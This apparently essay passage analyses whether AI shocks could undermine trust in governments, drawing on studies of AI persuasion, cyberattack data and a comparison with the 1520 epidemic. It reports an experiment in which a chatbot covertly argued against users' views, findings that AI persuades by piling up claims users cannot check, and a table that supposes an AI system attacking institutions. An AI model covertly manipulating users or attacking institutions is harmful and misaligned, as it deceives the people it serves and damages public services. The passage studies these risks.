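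The government's own announcements, three days earlier, had been less clear. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA warned of "a significant threat" in a separate notice. Both can be true, since a danger can be serious without being immediate, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. The joint statement was more reassuring, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took it as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent.

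Someone who compared these announcements might have decided that the companies understood the problem better than the government did. But the companies supported the official call to adopt newer cryptographic standards, which do not have the same weaknesses, and told everybody to follow the NSA's advice rather than offering themselves as an alternative authority.

The companies were not immune either, since both still had to move their own systems to the new standards and planned to finish in the first half of 2027. They knew about the danger early, which is useful but less impressive than staying healthy in a town full of dying people. Early knowledge can also arouse suspicion, as the French captive's warning in New England could have done, because people could see a company that finds a dangerous weakness as either a protector or a threat.

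People can come to trust an AI system by using it. In one experiment, the average trust of people who used a new chatbot for four weeks rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The increase was small, and the researchers were paying them to use the chatbot. It is also weak evidence that people would accept AI as an authority, because people trust satellite navigation without thinking it has a right to command them. To find out whether people see AI as a rival authority, a survey would have to ask which they would obey if an AI system and their government gave conflicting instructions.

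A few people treat chatbots as a source of spiritual authority. In May 2025 Miles Klee described in Rolling Stone several people who believed ChatGPT had revealed cosmic secrets to them or given them a special mission. Most of the stories came from worried relatives, so they can't show how common such beliefs are. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, let visitors talk to an AI version of Jesus in its confessional. The Guardian reported that about two-thirds of the roughly 230 visitors who gave feedback found it a spiritual experience. But the visitors had chosen to come, and the church itself had put the machine there.

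Klee's subjects resemble followers of a new prophet, while the Lucerne visitors were using a new tool inside an old institution. The first kind of authority would threaten existing priests more. But it would probably be hard to build a movement around it, because each person had a private conversation and received a different revelation, whereas a prophet like Tenskwatawa gave everyone the same message.

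### Can AI change whom people follow?

Chatbots could still draw people away from an authority by arguing with them one at a time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

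The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They increased agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something unrelated, but the AI systems increased it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers, who ask people on the street or at the door to support a cause, were also less persuasive than the AI systems. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did clearly better than the AI average.

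The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people were very bad at noticing which claims were false. This could be especially dangerous after a disaster, when reliable facts are scarce.

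The persuasion affected behaviour as well as opinions. In the last experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. But most of these effects did not last. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision about donating had disappeared after about four and a half months.

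People must also have such a conversation in the first place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

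The single conversation moved support for a basic income by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by only about one point, which could have been chance. But a more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation topics to create more openings. Those who did usually got a brief remark in a conversation about something else. Users also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to continue using it.

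These results make it unlikely that a company could quietly turn people against their government in normal times. A shock could change this by making people ask questions. If an openly persuasive conversation reduces support for the government by 21 points, as in the experiment, and 1 percent of the population has one, average support falls by about 0.2 points. If a disaster raises that share to 30 percent, average support falls by about 6 points. At the rate of decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found, only about one of those points would remain some months later, unless people kept having such conversations.

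Six points could decide an election, but the example probably overstates the effect on legitimacy. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and loyalty to a country or a constitution is usually much stronger. People who change their minds about a policy also normally still accept that the same parliament should decide on it.

AI can also persuade people in the government's favour. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI considerably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. After an attack, chatbots could correct false rumours about who was responsible or spread them, depending on how AI companies had trained and instructed them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this choice could give the companies great influence even if all sides in a dispute had access to the same AI.

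### Repeated attacks and resilience

AI makes the remaining condition, repeated blows, easier to meet because it reduces an attacker's work. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency thought they were faster and cheaper than earlier attacks but not new in kind. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the October breaches probably involved AI.

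The number of attacks matters less than whether they hit the same institution again before it recovers. The German research institute SWP (2026) counts 351 significant cyberattacks on health care worldwide between 2022 and 2025, about one every four days. They were spread over many countries, so most hospitals had time to recover. A hospital that takes three weeks to restore its systems can cope with an attack every few months, but if it suffered one every two weeks, it would never be fully working, and patients would have good reason to go elsewhere.

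In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and argue that societies should put much more effort into surviving such shocks. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how quickly people and organisations can change. They write that existing institutions are an important source of stability in the meantime, although they need serious reform. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that controlling what AI systems can do would not be enough, and that societies also had to get better at adapting to them.

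The British agency's findings partly support this view, since it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. But resilience requires time and staff, and an attacker with AI may be able to change methods faster than a small hospital can replace its computers. Institutions' slowness protects people from the hasty adoption of AI, but it also delays repairs. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest as a case for preparing early, before repeated attacks become normal.

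### How an AI shock would differ from a contact epidemic

The three kinds of shock would meet the four conditions to different degrees. These are judgments about plausible cases, not forecasts:

| Condition | Accident | Attack by people using AI | Attack by an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority claimed control | Partly; the maker shares the blame | Yes | Partly; more if the state regulates AI |
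| Response visibly failed | Only if people notice the harm | Likely if essential services stop | Possibly, but disclosure may take months |
| Protected rival at hand | Unlikely | Possibly a hostile state or a better-defended company | Possibly the AI system itself; its maker would be a suspect |
| Blows recurred before recovery | Possible where many institutions use the same software | Most likely | Possible if the system can act in many places at once |

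Investigators can usually learn much more about an AI shock than anyone in 1520 could about smallpox. They can examine computer records, question the company and publish an explanation. In the Düsseldorf survey, people who knew more about the attack felt less dread and lost less confidence in the government because of it. Gomez and Shandler therefore advise governments to release more information after an attack.

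Openness is harder when the information could help another attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the details of the cryptographic weaknesses secret for this reason, so the public had to trust their assurances. People may also reject a correct explanation. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, a study of how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack, found signs of political polarization, especially over the threat from Russia.

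Modern societies also have many institutions that can replace one another. If a national government fails, local authorities, courts, hospitals and charities may still work, and voters can replace their leaders without abandoning the system, as the Athenians did with Pericles. These backups help only if they don't all fail together. Suppose a country has three payment systems, each with a 5 percent chance of failing during an attack. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in about one attack in 8,000. If all three depend on the same faulty software, the chance could be close to 5 percent.

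One of the worst features of the epidemic of 1520 was that too few people were well enough to look after the sick. Shared software and cryptography could create a similar problem, because a fault that disabled banks, hospitals and government offices at the same time would leave few institutions able to help the others.

No group of people is clearly immune to AI shocks. Companies and governments use much of the same technology as everyone else, and those with better defences can still lose electricity or suppliers. An AI system cannot catch a disease, but in a deadly pandemic it would still need power stations, data centres and people to maintain them, so it could not remain unharmed for long in a society that had stopped working.
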